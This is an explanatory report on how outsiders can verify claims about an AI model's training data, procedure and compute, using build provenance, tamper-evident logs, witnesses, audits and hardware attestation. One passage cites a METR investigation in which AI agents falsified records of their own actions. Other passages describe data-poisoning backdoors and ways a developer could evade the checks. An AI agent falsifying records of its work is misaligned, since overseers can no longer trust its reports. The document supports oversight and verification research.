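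The provenance correctly recorded that a GitHub-hosted machine had built the packages from TanStack's own code repository, using its official release workflow on the main branch. A customer who checked these details would have found them all as expected. The warning sign, which was not in the provenance, was that both release jobs had failed, yet packages had appeared while they ran. Standard verification tools do not check a job's outcome.

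Several reports said the packages met SLSA level 3, but the SLSA project pointed out that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2 and that level 3 forbids both the poisoned cache and the exposed signing identity. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but its correction follows from the written requirements. The project also concedes that once hostile code is running inside a trusted job, no later check of the record can undo the damage.

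A training cluster has similar weak points because its jobs share stores of prepared data and checkpoints. Someone who altered a stored checkpoint between jobs could change Model M, and the next job would accurately record that it loaded the altered file. People would discover the change only by comparing the hash of the checkpoint each job loaded with the hash of the one the previous job saved.

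### How complete the list of inputs has to be

Verifiers with questions about data depend on the list of resolved dependencies, but under SLSA, "Completeness is best effort, at least through SLSA Build L3." Level 3 is the highest level, so a platform can meet every requirement and still leave inputs out. In the specification's example, a build downloads a script, which then downloads an archive. The list should include both, but a platform that misses the archive still conforms. At level 2, the build job may even write the list itself.

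The external parameters must be complete at level 3, so a verifier can rely on them more. But the specification does not require builds to be hermetic, which roughly means running without network access, and it lets a job use machines outside the platform. An early draft had a fourth level with hermetic builds and full dependency lists, which the project now treats as possible future additions.

In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) measured how often lists of inputs are incomplete in machine learning. They studied 714 public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool in which engineers list the inputs of each stage of their work, such as preparing data, training or evaluation. DVC reruns a stage only when something on its list has changed. If a file that engineers forgot to list changes, DVC keeps the old result, which was computed from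 the previous version of that file.

The two researchers replayed 38,083 saved changes from these projects and compared each stage's list with the code and configuration files that an automatic analysis found it used. In 66 per cent of the projects, at least one stage used code that was missing from its list. Most of the gaps did no harm, because the missing file seldom changed by itself. But 3.3 per cent of the changes left an out-of-date result in place, and this happened at least once in 31 per cent of the projects. The researchers inspected 40 such cases by hand and found that 36 involved a real unlisted input, and that in 14 the change had plausibly altered the result.

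One of the projects values homes for property tax in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024 its staff corrected a line in the script that calculates how evenly the model treats different properties. The script wasn't on the stage's list, so DVC would have kept the old statistics. The staff added the scripts to the lists that August. The replay found out-of-date results in 83 of the 264 changes before then and in none of the 141 after.

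Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a release gate, a program that decides whether a model can be released, and tested it on nine kinds of faulty evidence. It stopped eight, including edited records and results copied from another deployment. A simpler gate that mainly verified signatures stopped three. Both gates missed an input that had been left off the list of inputs, because every hash on the list matched.

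The study is weaker evidence about a large developer than about small projects. Only 22 of the 714 projects had five or more stars on GitHub, a rough sign of how many people follow them. Engineers had written the lists by hand, and nobody had signed them. The analysis looked for missing code and settings but could not detect data read from outside the project, which a verifier of Model M would most want to find. But automatically adding every imported code file to the lists cut the share of changes with out-of-date results from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent. A developer who lets software record the inputs will probably leave out much less by accident, but could still leave things out on purpose.

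### What the record supports for Model M

A build attestation best supports the claim that a weights file is the one it describes, because the attestation's subject contains the file's hash. Anyone with the file can check it against that hash, whether or not they trust the builder's account of where the file came from.

For inclusion, a trusted builder's record shows that the job fetched the files of D, but not that the model learned from all of them. If the training program skipped 40 files after a restart, the dependency list would look the same, so a verifier would also have to read the program, which the record identifies by its exact version. A customer without a copy of D learns even less, because a list of hashes doesn't reveal the files' contents. One remedy is a verification summary, as SLSA calls it, in which an auditor whom the customer trusts examines the full record, including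 confidential parts, and publishes a signed statement of the result.

The list of files is exhaustive only if the job could not reach any undeclared data. The platform would have to cut the job off from the internet and other storage, and let in only listed files, on all 5,000 chips throughout the run. Without that isolation, an engineer could stream a 1,001st file into the job and the record would still pass every check. A verifier would need evidence of the isolation from someone other than the developer. The newspaper would also have trouble confirming that its articles were excluded, because D contains large web collections and a collection's hash doesn't reveal whether a particular article is inside. Even with a hash for each article, the newspaper would miss a copy that differed by one character.

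The record supports the claim about the training procedure for the jobs it covers. If the developer ran a second fine-tuning job on the same platform and published the resulting weights, the customer would see that their hash did not match the old record. But if the developer ran the extra fine-tuning elsewhere, it could use the altered weights as an input to a final, properly recorded job. The verifier would then see an input with no record of its own.

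The provenance record contains no evidence about concealed behaviour. Every field would be accurate even if someone had used hostile web pages in D to plant a trigger phrase.

The attestation gives only a rough upper bound on compute. If the settings include the number of chips, the start and finish times cap the run at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is what 5,000 chips could do at full speed in 46.3 days. That is two and a half times the declared total and above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the cap can't show whether Model M exceeded the threshold. The platform has no record of experiments or runs that the developer never submitted to it, so outsiders can't tell from its records whether any took place.

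### Runs made of many jobs

The table for Model M assumed a single uninterrupted job, but large training runs are interrupted and restarted. SLSA treats each build as an independent execution in a fresh environment, and level 3 forbids one build from influencing the environment of the next. A restarted training job, however, has to continue from where the last one stopped.

The two can fit together if the developer treats each job as a separate build, with the last checkpoint as a declared input and the next checkpoint as the output. The verifier then follows a chain of records from the final weights back to the randomly initialized ones. A run like Llama 3's, which was interrupted hundreds of times, would have hundreds of records. The verifier needs all of them, because SLSA's levels apply to one build at a time, and a final job at level 3 could start from a checkpoint that has no provenance.

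Changes made partway through training are harder to assess. Verifiers check provenance by comparing it with what they expect, and for software those expectations usually come from earlier releases built the same way from the same repository. A developer trains a model of this size only once, so there is no earlier run to compare. If the record for job 31 shows a lower learning rate than the record for job 30, the verifier can see the change but can't tell whether it is an ordinary repair, like the one Meta's engineers made to OPT-175B, or the start of something undeclared.

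Another problem arises when an engineer connects to a running job and adjusts it, because level 3 requires the platform to record all such outside influence among the external parameters. If staff restart the job by hand on machines outside the recording platform, the chain has a gap. The verifier must then either reject a run that may be honest or accept that someone could have trained on other data during the gap. The chain also omits abandoned branches, since it leads back only through the ancestors of the final weights. A verifier who wanted to know the developer's total compute would need records of those branches too.

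Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) built Atlas, a system that links records in this way. At each stage of a model's development, Atlas hashes every input and output and signs a record with a key generated in a trusted execution environment. Each new record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so nobody can later replace an earlier record unnoticed. A public log stores the records, and Atlas checks each file against the log before a job uses it.

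In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8 per cent to training time. The tests fine-tuned two small existing models, a version of the language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. The researchers work at Intel, whose processors provided the protected environment. Atlas does not yet fully cover the graphics chips that do most of the computation in a large run, and the researchers left training across many machines for future work. The 8 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much Atlas would slow the training of Model M. Spoczynski and colleagues also argue that the log would help expose undeclared inputs, but they did not test this, and the log can only contain what the recording software observed.

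### Bills of materials and the promotion gate

A bill of materials lists a product's components, and a machine-learning bill of materials does the same for a model. SLSA compares such lists to the ingredients on a food label, and its own rules to the factory hygiene and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable. A developer could quickly type up a bill of materials for Model M. Provenance can make the list more credible by recording which process produced it.

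*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes using signed in-toto statements and a machine-learning bill of materials at a "promotion gate", a checkpoint that a model must pass before an organisation trains it further or deploys it. The in-toto statements record the training run's data versions, code, libraries, settings, random seeds, chip type, and start and finish times. The bill of materials covers the release, including the file's hash, whether custom code comes with the weights, security scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate then allows, quarantines or blocks the model.

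In Tan and colleagues' example, a team downloads another party's checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a file format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and records what is missing. This would protect a hospital from a malicious download of Model M, but the paper is a four-page proposal with a plan for testing and no measurements. Its list of training claims includes the type of chip but not how many were used, so a regulator could not work out total compute from it. They also state that integrity checks alone cannot rule out backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a rare trigger.

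### Comparing hashes before serving a model

Most customers never download Model M, so someone else has to check the hash for them. A hosting provider, whose servers answer customers' requests, could do this each time it loads the model. The developer would publish its signed attestation, and the assessors would publish the hash of the weights they tested. The provider's software would then hash the file as it loads and start the model only if the hashes match. SLSA describes the same arrangement for ordinary software, in which servers automatically check a program's provenance before running it.

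Gan and Ghodsi report that GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds to hash on a CPU. At that rate, and with the same number of bytes per weight, a model the size of Llama 3 405B would take nearly two hours. Their system, Sentry, instead hashes the weights on GPUs as they load into GPU memory. It was up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline for models and up to 180 times faster for data sets, so hashing time is a weak reason to skip the check. Sentry can also hash each layer of a model separately, so a customer who fine-tunes only the last few layers can prove that the others did not change.

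The hashes can still differ for innocent reasons, because compressing Model M or converting it to another format changes its hash. The provider then needs another attestation for that step, with the original weights as input and the new file as output, so that a customer can trace the new file back to the weights that the assessors tested.

The customer also has to trust the provider to run the check. A dishonest provider can hash the right file and answer from a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the answers and has no hash to compare. The problem is worse when the developer hosts the model itself, because the same company then writes the record, checks it and reports the result. Sentry's design assumes honest users and covers tampering only until the weights reach the chip. Evidence about what a server is running has to come from the server's hardware.

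Even an honest provider hashes only the files it is told to hash. If it also loaded an adapter (a small set of extra weights) or put standing instructions in front of every customer's question, Model M's behaviour would change while its main weights still matched. The provider also needs a fixed hash to check against. If its software looks up the hash of "the current version", the developer can publish new weights and a new hash together in May, and the check will pass. A customer who relies on the March assessment should ask for the check to use the March hash itself.

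A regulator could require providers to serve only models whose hashes are on an approved list, and the check would enforce this rule on providers who cooperate. A list of banned models would do very little, because changing a single weight gives the file a new hash.

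## Logs and declarations kept by the developer

Model M's training may take hundreds of jobs, with engineers changing settings between them, and a build attestation covers only one job. To follow the whole run, a verifier needs a log, which is a dated list of what happened in order. Meta's OPT logbook is one example. Model M's developer could keep a similar log, but if it gave the log to an auditor a year later, it could first delete an awkward entry. Signing each entry would not prevent tampering, because the developer could discard a signed entry or sign a new one with an old date. A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect such changes.

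### How a tamper-evident log works

The simplest design is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before it. If the developer changes entry 12, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 13. To hide the change, the developer would have to rewrite every later entry, and the last hash would then differ from the one outsiders recorded earlier.

Long hash chains are slow to check because the verifier has to work through all the entries in between. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a Merkle tree that grows as entries arrive. Proving that a particular event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, but took 3 kilobytes with their prototype.

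Suppose that Model M's log has only seven entries.

| Entry | What the developer records |
|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of the list of files in D |
| 2 | Hashes of the code, the settings and the padded random seed |
| 3 | Hash of the random starting weights |
| 4 | Job 1: starting weights in, first checkpoint out |
| 5 | Job 2: first checkpoint in, pre-trained weights out |
| 6 | Hash of the list of fine-tuning examples |
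| 7 | Job 3 (fine-tuning): pre-trained weights in, released weights out |

On the first day of training, when the log has three entries, the developer publishes a signed head, which records the root of the tree, the number of entries and the time. After fine-tuning, it publishes another head for all seven entries. The verifier can then use a consistency proof, a short list of hashes that connects the two heads, to check whether the first three entries are still the same.

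Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, work through a tree of this size. Their document specifies Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. If h1 to h7 are the hashes of Model M's seven entries, the log software combines them as follows:

- h12 = hash of h1 and h2; h34 = hash of h3 and h4; h56 = hash of h5 and h6
- h1234 = hash of h12 and h34
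- h567 = hash of h56 and h7
- new root = hash of h1234 and h567

The old root, which covered three entries, was the hash of h12 and h3. To prove consistency, the developer sends four hashes: h3, h4, h12 and h567. The verifier hashes h12 with h3 and checks the result against the old head. The verifier then computes h34 from h3 and h4, h1234 from h12 and h34, and the new root from h1234 and h567, and checks that root against the new head. If both match, the first three entries have not changed. A developer who had replaced the list of files in D after the first day could not produce four hashes that pass both checks.

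For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 hashes, and the verifier never sees the entries. Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 events per second to its log on one processor core. At that rate, logging each of the 1.2 million training steps Meta planned for Llama 3 would have taken about 11 minutes of computing.

### Outside witnesses

The developer could still keep two logs, one for the regulator and one for customers. Each log would pass its own consistency proofs, so the regulator and customers would discover the difference only if they compared signed heads. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever submits an entry to pass the new signed head to auditors immediately, and they assume that at least one auditor is honest. Tampering will also go undetected if nobody examines the log. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that in Certificate Transparency, too, a misbehaving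 log operator can show different versions of the log to different people.

Outside parties called witnesses can make it harder for a developer to maintain two versions of its log. A witness remembers the last head it saw. The specification *tlog cosignature* describes how a witness checks that a new head is consistent with the log's history and then adds its own signature. If a customer requires signatures from several witnesses, a developer with two versions of the log would have to deceive or recruit enough of them to get those signatures.

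Model M's developer will not want to publish entries about its data or settings. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) defines a standard way to register signed statements that can keep their contents private. The standard, known as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The developer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its own published rules, adds the statement to a log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, and returns a signed receipt. Anyone can check the receipt later without contacting the service. If the statement is sensitive, the developer can sign and register only a hash of it.

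*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes keeping the whole log on the developer's machines and sending witnesses only a signed summary at regular intervals. Mih calls these summaries checkpoints, but they are unrelated to saved weights. Each summary commits to the entire log so far and repeats the previous summary's commitment. The developer must announce the longest interval it will allow between summaries, so that witnesses notice if one is missing. A witness that vouches for the log's history must refuse any summary that does not follow from the last one it accepted.

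The interval between summaries also limits backdating. If the developer sends a summary every 24 hours and the witness takes an hour to confirm it, the developer could insert an entry up to 25 hours late without detection. Witnesses do not protect entries made since the last witnessed summary. Mih does not count a witness run by the developer, since it is only a second copy. The proposal is one person's draft and may change, but the tools it relies on are well understood.

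### How a consistent log can omit a fine-tuning step

Once a witness has signed the head of a log, the developer can't change, remove or reorder the entries it covers without detection. The signature also shows that the entries existed by that time, but not that they were accurate or that the developer recorded everything it did.

Suppose Model M's declared fine-tuning job ends on a Monday. Before writing entry 7, the developer trains the resulting weights for two more days on undeclared examples. On Wednesday it writes entry 7, giving the hash of the final file as the output of job 3. Witnesses sign the new head, and every consistency proof passes. A customer who downloads Model M finds that its hash matches entry 7, but none of the log's seven entries mentions the extra training.

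Mih writes that a log can be perfectly witnessed and still contain false records. His design also cannot rule out a second, private log. Birkholz and colleagues warn that signers can make false statements, and can register some statements while withholding others.

The log does restrict when the developer can lie. If the developer had written entry 7 on Monday, a witness had signed the head that evening, and the developer had fine-tuned again on Tuesday, the released weights would no longer have matched entry 7. The developer would have needed an eighth entry to explain the difference. It might have described the extra training as a conversion to lower numerical precision, but a verifier with both files could repeat the conversion and compare the results. Even the seven-entry version contains a false statement about job 3, which re-running that job could expose. A developer that hides an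 abandoned experiment does not risk being caught this way, because no weights file depends on the experiment.

Certificate Transparency deals with omissions better because websites have to show their certificates to visitors. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force the companies that issue certificates to log them all. Customers could similarly refuse any copy of Model M whose hash is not in the developer's log. The developer would then have to log each file it releases, but not every job that helped to produce it.

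Errors can also enter a log without any decision by the developer's managers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), AI agents involved in an incident at OpenAI falsified parts of some records of their own actions.

### What the log would have to contain

Each of the nine claims about Model M needs different entries. The table gives the minimum.

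| Claim | Minimum entries |
|---|---|
| Inclusion | A hash for every file in D, and the files each job actually read |
| Exclusion | The same, plus a hash commitment to a searchable copy of the text |
| Exhaustiveness | Every file that any job opened, recorded automatically |
| Identity | Hashes of the weights that testers examined and of those on the servers after each update |
| Procedure | For each job, the weights in and out, the code, the settings and any manual change |
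| Behaviour | The tests, their results and the hash of the weights tested; no entry can settle the claim |
| Run total | For each job, the type and number of chips, the start and end times and the speed achieved |
| Developer total | The same for every job on every cluster, including experiments and abandoned branches |
| Absence | Every chip the developer owned or rented, and what each did, including when it was idle |

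A log can support a claim that a list is exhaustive, that a developer's total is correct, or that something is absent only if its entries cover everything, and a verifier can't tell from the log whether they do.

### How financial auditors treat a company's own records

Financial auditors have long dealt with this problem, since a company's accounts rest largely on records the company made itself. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of listed companies. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, an auditor who relies on information produced by the company should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls the company uses to ensure that. For Model M's log, these tests would check whether the entries are correct and whether any are missing.

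The standard also ranks evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence that auditors obtain themselves as better than evidence that reaches them indirectly. Questioning the company's staff is never enough by itself to support an important conclusion. Auditors also cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same kind, so ten thousand signed log entries from Model M's developer would still be evidence from inside the company.

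PCAOB also expects auditors to consider whether a test is designed to catch overstatement or understatement. For Model M, an auditor looking for false entries would start from the log and ask for the file, invoice or checkpoint behind each one. An auditor looking for missing entries would have to start from records that someone else keeps and check that each has a matching entry in the log. Sampling the developer's own inventory of D, as in the earlier example, can catch only false entries.

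Auditors sometimes ask a bank or customer directly for written confirmation. When the company passes on an outside record in electronic form, auditors should find out where it came from and how the company handled it. They should also test whether the company altered it, or test the controls that would prevent this. This requirement applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). By the same reasoning, an auditor should trust a cloud invoice less if Model M's developer forwards it by email than if the cloud company sends it directly.

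In the 2021 and 2022 US audit inspections, 17 per cent of the deficiencies found involved auditors who did too little to test whether data were accurate and complete, or to test the controls over the data. The standard for this testing covers financial audits, not claims about how a company trained a model. An auditor at the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose would rely much more on the company's word than a financial auditor does.

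Financial auditors also have more outside records to work with, because banks have records of most payments and customers have records of most sales. If a developer trains on its own chips with text it copied from the web, there may be no outside party that can confirm what a particular training job did.

### Outside records that could corroborate a training log

If Model M's developer rented its chips, the most useful outside record is the cloud company's bill, though it is much better evidence of total compute than of training procedure. Running 5,000 chips for 51 days takes about 6.1 million chip-hours. If the bill showed 8 million, an auditor could ask which jobs used the other 1.9 million. But a hidden fine-tuning step that ran on 500 chips for two days would add only 24,000 chip-hours, or 0.4 per cent. The auditor might easily take that for ordinary variation unless the cloud company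 broke down the usage by day and machine.

Cloud companies are not always independent of developers either. Amazon, for example, rents computing power to Anthropic and has invested in the company. An auditor would want to know about such a stake before relying on the cloud company's confirmation.

Data licences can reveal omissions from the developer's declared training data. If a publisher confirms that it delivered 200 files to the developer in March and none of them appears in the declaration, the auditor can ask what happened to them. The developer may have a good explanation, such as having licensed the files for a different model. A licence doesn't show that the files were used in training, and text that the developer copied without permission has no licence to check.

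Code hosting services record when they receive each change to a developer's code. Engineers can put any date they like on a change made with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, but they can't alter the host's record as easily. That record could show that the training code for Model M existed before the run began and wasn't a cleaner version written afterwards, but it can't show that the cluster ran that code.

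In a US copyright case, a court can order a developer to let the people suing it inspect its training data. The New York Times and other newspapers that sued OpenAI got this access in 2024, on computers that OpenAI provided. In a letter to the court that November, their lawyers reported that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the data, and that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and some file names, so the lawyers could no longer use it to work out where the newspapers' articles had gone into the models. The lawyers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the results deliberately. OpenAI denied deleting evidence and attributed the loss to a change in the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

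An inspection like this is well suited to checking a claim that certain data was excluded from training, and the court can punish a company that hides evidence, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to produce the right files. But the inspectors worked on OpenAI's machines with data OpenAI had supplied, so they too relied on that data being complete. The findings in such cases also often stay confidential unless they appear in court papers, so customers and regulators may never see them.

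### Fully open projects

Some developers publish nearly everything. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released OLMo 3 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, along with the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. Marin, the open project that changed its 32-billion-weight model partway through training, plans its experiments in public on the code host GitHub and publishes measurements from its runs. Outsiders can therefore see many of its decisions soon after the staff make them, including some that failed.

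A newspaper can search OLMo 3's published training data for its own articles without a court order. The model's developer also offers a tool, OlmoTrace, that finds passages in that data that match the model's answers word for word. OlmoTrace searches only the published data, so it cannot find an undeclared file. A missing match doesn't prove that such a file exists, because the model may have composed the wording itself.

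Readers of Meta's OPT logbook estimated how much of the time the training job was running, which can reveal an implausible compute claim. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of billions of links to images that developers had used to train image generators. He found more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse, about 1,000 of which outside organisations confirmed, and LAION withdrew the list. He could do this because the list was public, and outsiders could not have searched a company's private image collection in the same way.

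These checks tested the published records, but not whether the published data were all the data used. For OLMo 3 and Marin too, outside researchers have mostly used the data and checkpoints to study how models learn and what they memorise. Nobody seems to have published a complete re-run of either project's 32-billion-weight model. A re-run would need a large cluster for weeks and would bring the researchers little credit if everything matched.

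Open projects provide better evidence than a private log, because the developer cannot predict which part of the record an outsider will examine. An outsider with the data, the code and two neighbouring checkpoints can also repeat the training between those checkpoints. Most commercial developers will not publish this much because they fear competitors and lawsuits. Even in an open project, the measurements come from software that the staff installed on machines they control, so a verifier who doubts the staff needs a recorder that the staff cannot reprogram.

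## Hardware attestation

Some processors contain a signing key that even the machine's owner should not be able to extract. Chip makers include it so that a customer who rents a distant machine can check what software it is running before sending it private data. This feature could also serve a verifier of Model M as the recorder that the developer's staff cannot reprogram. But the standard reports from today's AI chips do not cover training, so someone has to add that. The design also assumes that the machine's owner is not the one who wants to cheat.

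### How a machine reports what it is running

The process begins when the machine powers on. A small program that the manufacturer fixed into the chip hashes the next piece of software before running it. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on through the firmware and the operating system. This is measured boot. The machine keeps the result in a register that software can add to but not overwrite, and each addition follows the same rule:

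new value = hash of (old value, hash of the next piece)

Software that loads later therefore can't erase the record of what loaded earlier. If an engineer replaced the third of ten pieces of software, the register would end on an unexpected value, and nobody knows a practical way to restore the expected one. Measured boot only records what loads, while a companion feature, secure boot, blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Signed firmware can still have a known flaw, so verifiers want the record as well.

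The manufacturer also gives each chip a unique private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. A verifier can then question the machine from anywhere:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The chip signs a report that contains the nonce and the measured values.
3. The verifier checks that the signature leads back through the certificates to the manufacturer, and that the nonce is the right one. Without a nonce, the developer could save a good report on Monday and send it again on Friday, after changing the software.
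4. The verifier compares the measured values with reference values, which are the hashes that the manufacturer publishes for approved versions.

Most servers already have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which stores and signs such measurements. A trusted execution environment also isolates the software it measures. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the usual versions on servers, isolate a whole virtual machine from the rest of the computer, including the owner's management software. Software inside the virtual machine can put its own data in a free field of the report, and the processor signs this data together with the measurements. Any scheme for attesting training on these processors relies on that field.

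### What an NVIDIA report contains

Graphics processors gained the feature later, and NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, was the first commercial one to have it. NVIDIA has published few specifications, so Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced the design together from patents, talks, the one open-source component and their own experiments. Most of them work at IBM Research.

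An H100's attestation report holds 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component such as a piece of firmware or a setting. It also identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates and uses NVIDIA's online service to check whether any have been revoked. It then downloads NVIDIA's signed reference files and compares the report's hashes with them.

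NVIDIA's software turns the outcome into a list of claims. In version 3.0, *GPU Claims* defines 31 claims for each GPU, and most of them record whether a particular check succeeded. If Model M's chips were H100s, a verifier could learn the following about each chip.

| Subject | NVIDIA's claims | What the verifier learns about one of Model M's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Hardware model, unique identifier, firmware maker | Which chip answered |
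| Authenticity | Certificates valid and not revoked, signature verified | It is a real NVIDIA chip |
| Freshness | Nonce matches | It answered this request |
| Firmware and driver | Version numbers, reference files verified, measurements match | It runs versions that NVIDIA approves |
| Settings | Secure boot on or off, debugging on or off | Nobody has left a debugging route open |
| Connections (optional) | Links to NVIDIA's network switches | Which switch ports it connects to |

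The list has no separate entry for whether the chip is in its protected mode. According to Gu and colleagues, the signed report covers the current security settings, so if the mode were wrong, the verifier's software would find a mismatch.

None of the 31 claims identifies a program, a data set, a set of weights or a number of operations. A chip that trained Model M on D, one that trained on pirated books and one that sat idle could all produce the same claims. A regulator with 5,000 perfect reports could conclude that the developer had access to 5,000 genuine chips with approved firmware.

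NVIDIA's attestation claims about the driver cover less than their name suggests. In a thread on the company's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that the check still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply explains that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver program on the main processor. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but it fits the user's experiment. Because the driver handles the keys that protect traffic to the GPU, a verifier also needs a report from the main processor.

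Outsiders can't examine most of the rest. Gu's team could not establish which of two security processors on the chip generates the report, because NVIDIA's patents point to one and a company talk points to the other. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a later talk by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), concluded that the system secures bulk data but not always the information around it, and that the proprietary parts still make it hard to analyze. A verifier who accepts an H100's report is trusting NVIDIA that these parts work as intended.

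### Adding the data and the weights

To connect a model to its training, the verifier needs a training program that hashes its inputs and outputs. The program must be part of the measured software, or the developer could replace it with one that reports false hashes.

Laminator, an early system of this kind, ran the whole training job inside an enclave, a protected area for a single program on an Intel processor. The enclave signed hashes of the training data, the settings, the model's design and the finished weights. The examples in *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*, a set of slides by Asokan, one of Laminator's builders, are small classifiers for images, text and census records. Enclaves of this type cannot use a GPU efficiently, which rules out training language models of any useful size.

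The start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, built a prototype called AICert that uses GPUs. It runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, measures the machine's software with a TPM, and ties the hashes of the code and data to the hash of the resulting weights. In *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, Aguirre and Millet (2024) acknowledge that it works only for fine-tuning on data that is public online, that no third party had audited it, and that its robustness was untested. They also write that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. The certificate cannot confirm this, because it would be equally valid if the training data were poisoned. Aguirre and Millet list detecting such data among the problems they had yet to address.

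A more complete design comes from Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*. It joins a report from an Intel processor to one from an H100. Suppose that Model M's developer used it for the declared fine-tuning step:

1. An auditor sends a nonce and names the job.
2. The processor hashes the virtual machine, which contains the training program, before starting it.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys, so that the GPU in the report is the GPU that does the work.
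4. The program hashes the pre-trained weights, the settings and the examples as it uses them.
5. When training ends, the program hashes the new weights.
6. The program puts the name of the operation, the nonce and the hashes into the free field, and the processor signs everything. The evidence includes the GPU's report.

The auditor checks both reports, compares the hash of the virtual machine with that of a program the auditor has already read, and then looks at the hashes of the data and weights. The data and weights can stay on the developer's machines.

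Hardware attestation would have exposed the false log entry in the earlier example, where the developer secretly fine-tuned the model for two more days and then recorded the final file as the output of the declared job. The measured program would have signed the hash of Monday's weights. To get a signature for Wednesday's weights, the developer would have had to train them with the same program, which would also have hashed the undeclared examples.

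Hardware attestation is also the first evidence discussed so far that could help show a list of training inputs is complete, at least for one job. An auditor who has read the program knows every input it can accept, and adding a file would change a hash. But the starting weights are also an input and could reflect any amount of earlier training, so the auditor would still need the chain of records back to the random weights.

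### Hashing data that arrives in random order

Step 4 in the list above is difficult because training data is usually too large for the protected memory. The data stays on an ordinary disk that the developer controls, and the program fetches records in random order. If the program hashed the disk once at the start, the developer could swap the files afterwards. If it chained the hashes of the records as they arrived, the result would depend on the order, and nobody could compare it with a published value.

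Chantasantitam's team uses a multiset hash, which gives the same result whatever order the records are in. The program turns each record into a number, multiplies the numbers, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. If three records have the numbers 2, 5 and 7 and the prime is 11, the product is 70 and the remainder is 4. If the developer replaces the record that gives 7 with one that gives 3, the product is 30 and the remainder is 8. The real prime has 2,048 bits, so nobody can feasibly find a different set of records with the same result. The program also attaches each record's position in the data set before hashing, so it would detect a disk that returned record 40 instead of record 12.

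An auditor may have only an ordinary hash of the data set, from a regulator's files or a log. In that case, a separate signed job reads the data once and computes both hashes, which shows that they belong to the same data.

Signed jobs can also let a verifier check facts about data it isn't allowed to see. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) ran a filter for toxic or abusive text as a measured program before training on the output. The auditor learns that this filter produced the data set with this hash, without seeing the text. The filter took 257 seconds for each data provider, about 2 per cent of the time needed to train a small language model. In the same way, model M's developer could run a program that searches D for a newspaper's articles and sign the number of matches. The newspaper and the developer would still have to agree on what counts as a match.

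### Evidence from the start of a run and from the run itself

Guo and colleagues argue that most uses of trusted execution environments prove the wrong thing. The usual report describes the machine's state when the software starts, often before the data has arrived. A verifier can conclude that the right program was loaded, but not what happened afterwards, which determines what the model learned.

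In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their data. For instance, each hospital in a group trains on its own patients' records and sends only changes to the weights. A hospital could skip the step that removes personal details, or train on less data than it promised to save money, and its updates would still look plausible to the other hospitals.

In ExclaveFL, every step produces a signed record containing hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. An auditor links these records into a graph by matching each step's outputs to the inputs of later steps. If someone altered the data between two steps, the hashes won't match and the link will be missing. If a participant, such as a hospital, left out a step, the graph will have the wrong shape. The developer can't hide a record that the final weights depend on, because removing it leaves a gap in the graph.

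A record proves only that the code ran at least once with those inputs and outputs. The hospital may have run it fifty times and submitted the result it liked best. Like a chain of build records, the graph also leaves out abandoned branches, so for Model M it would support the procedure claim but would not establish the developer's total compute.

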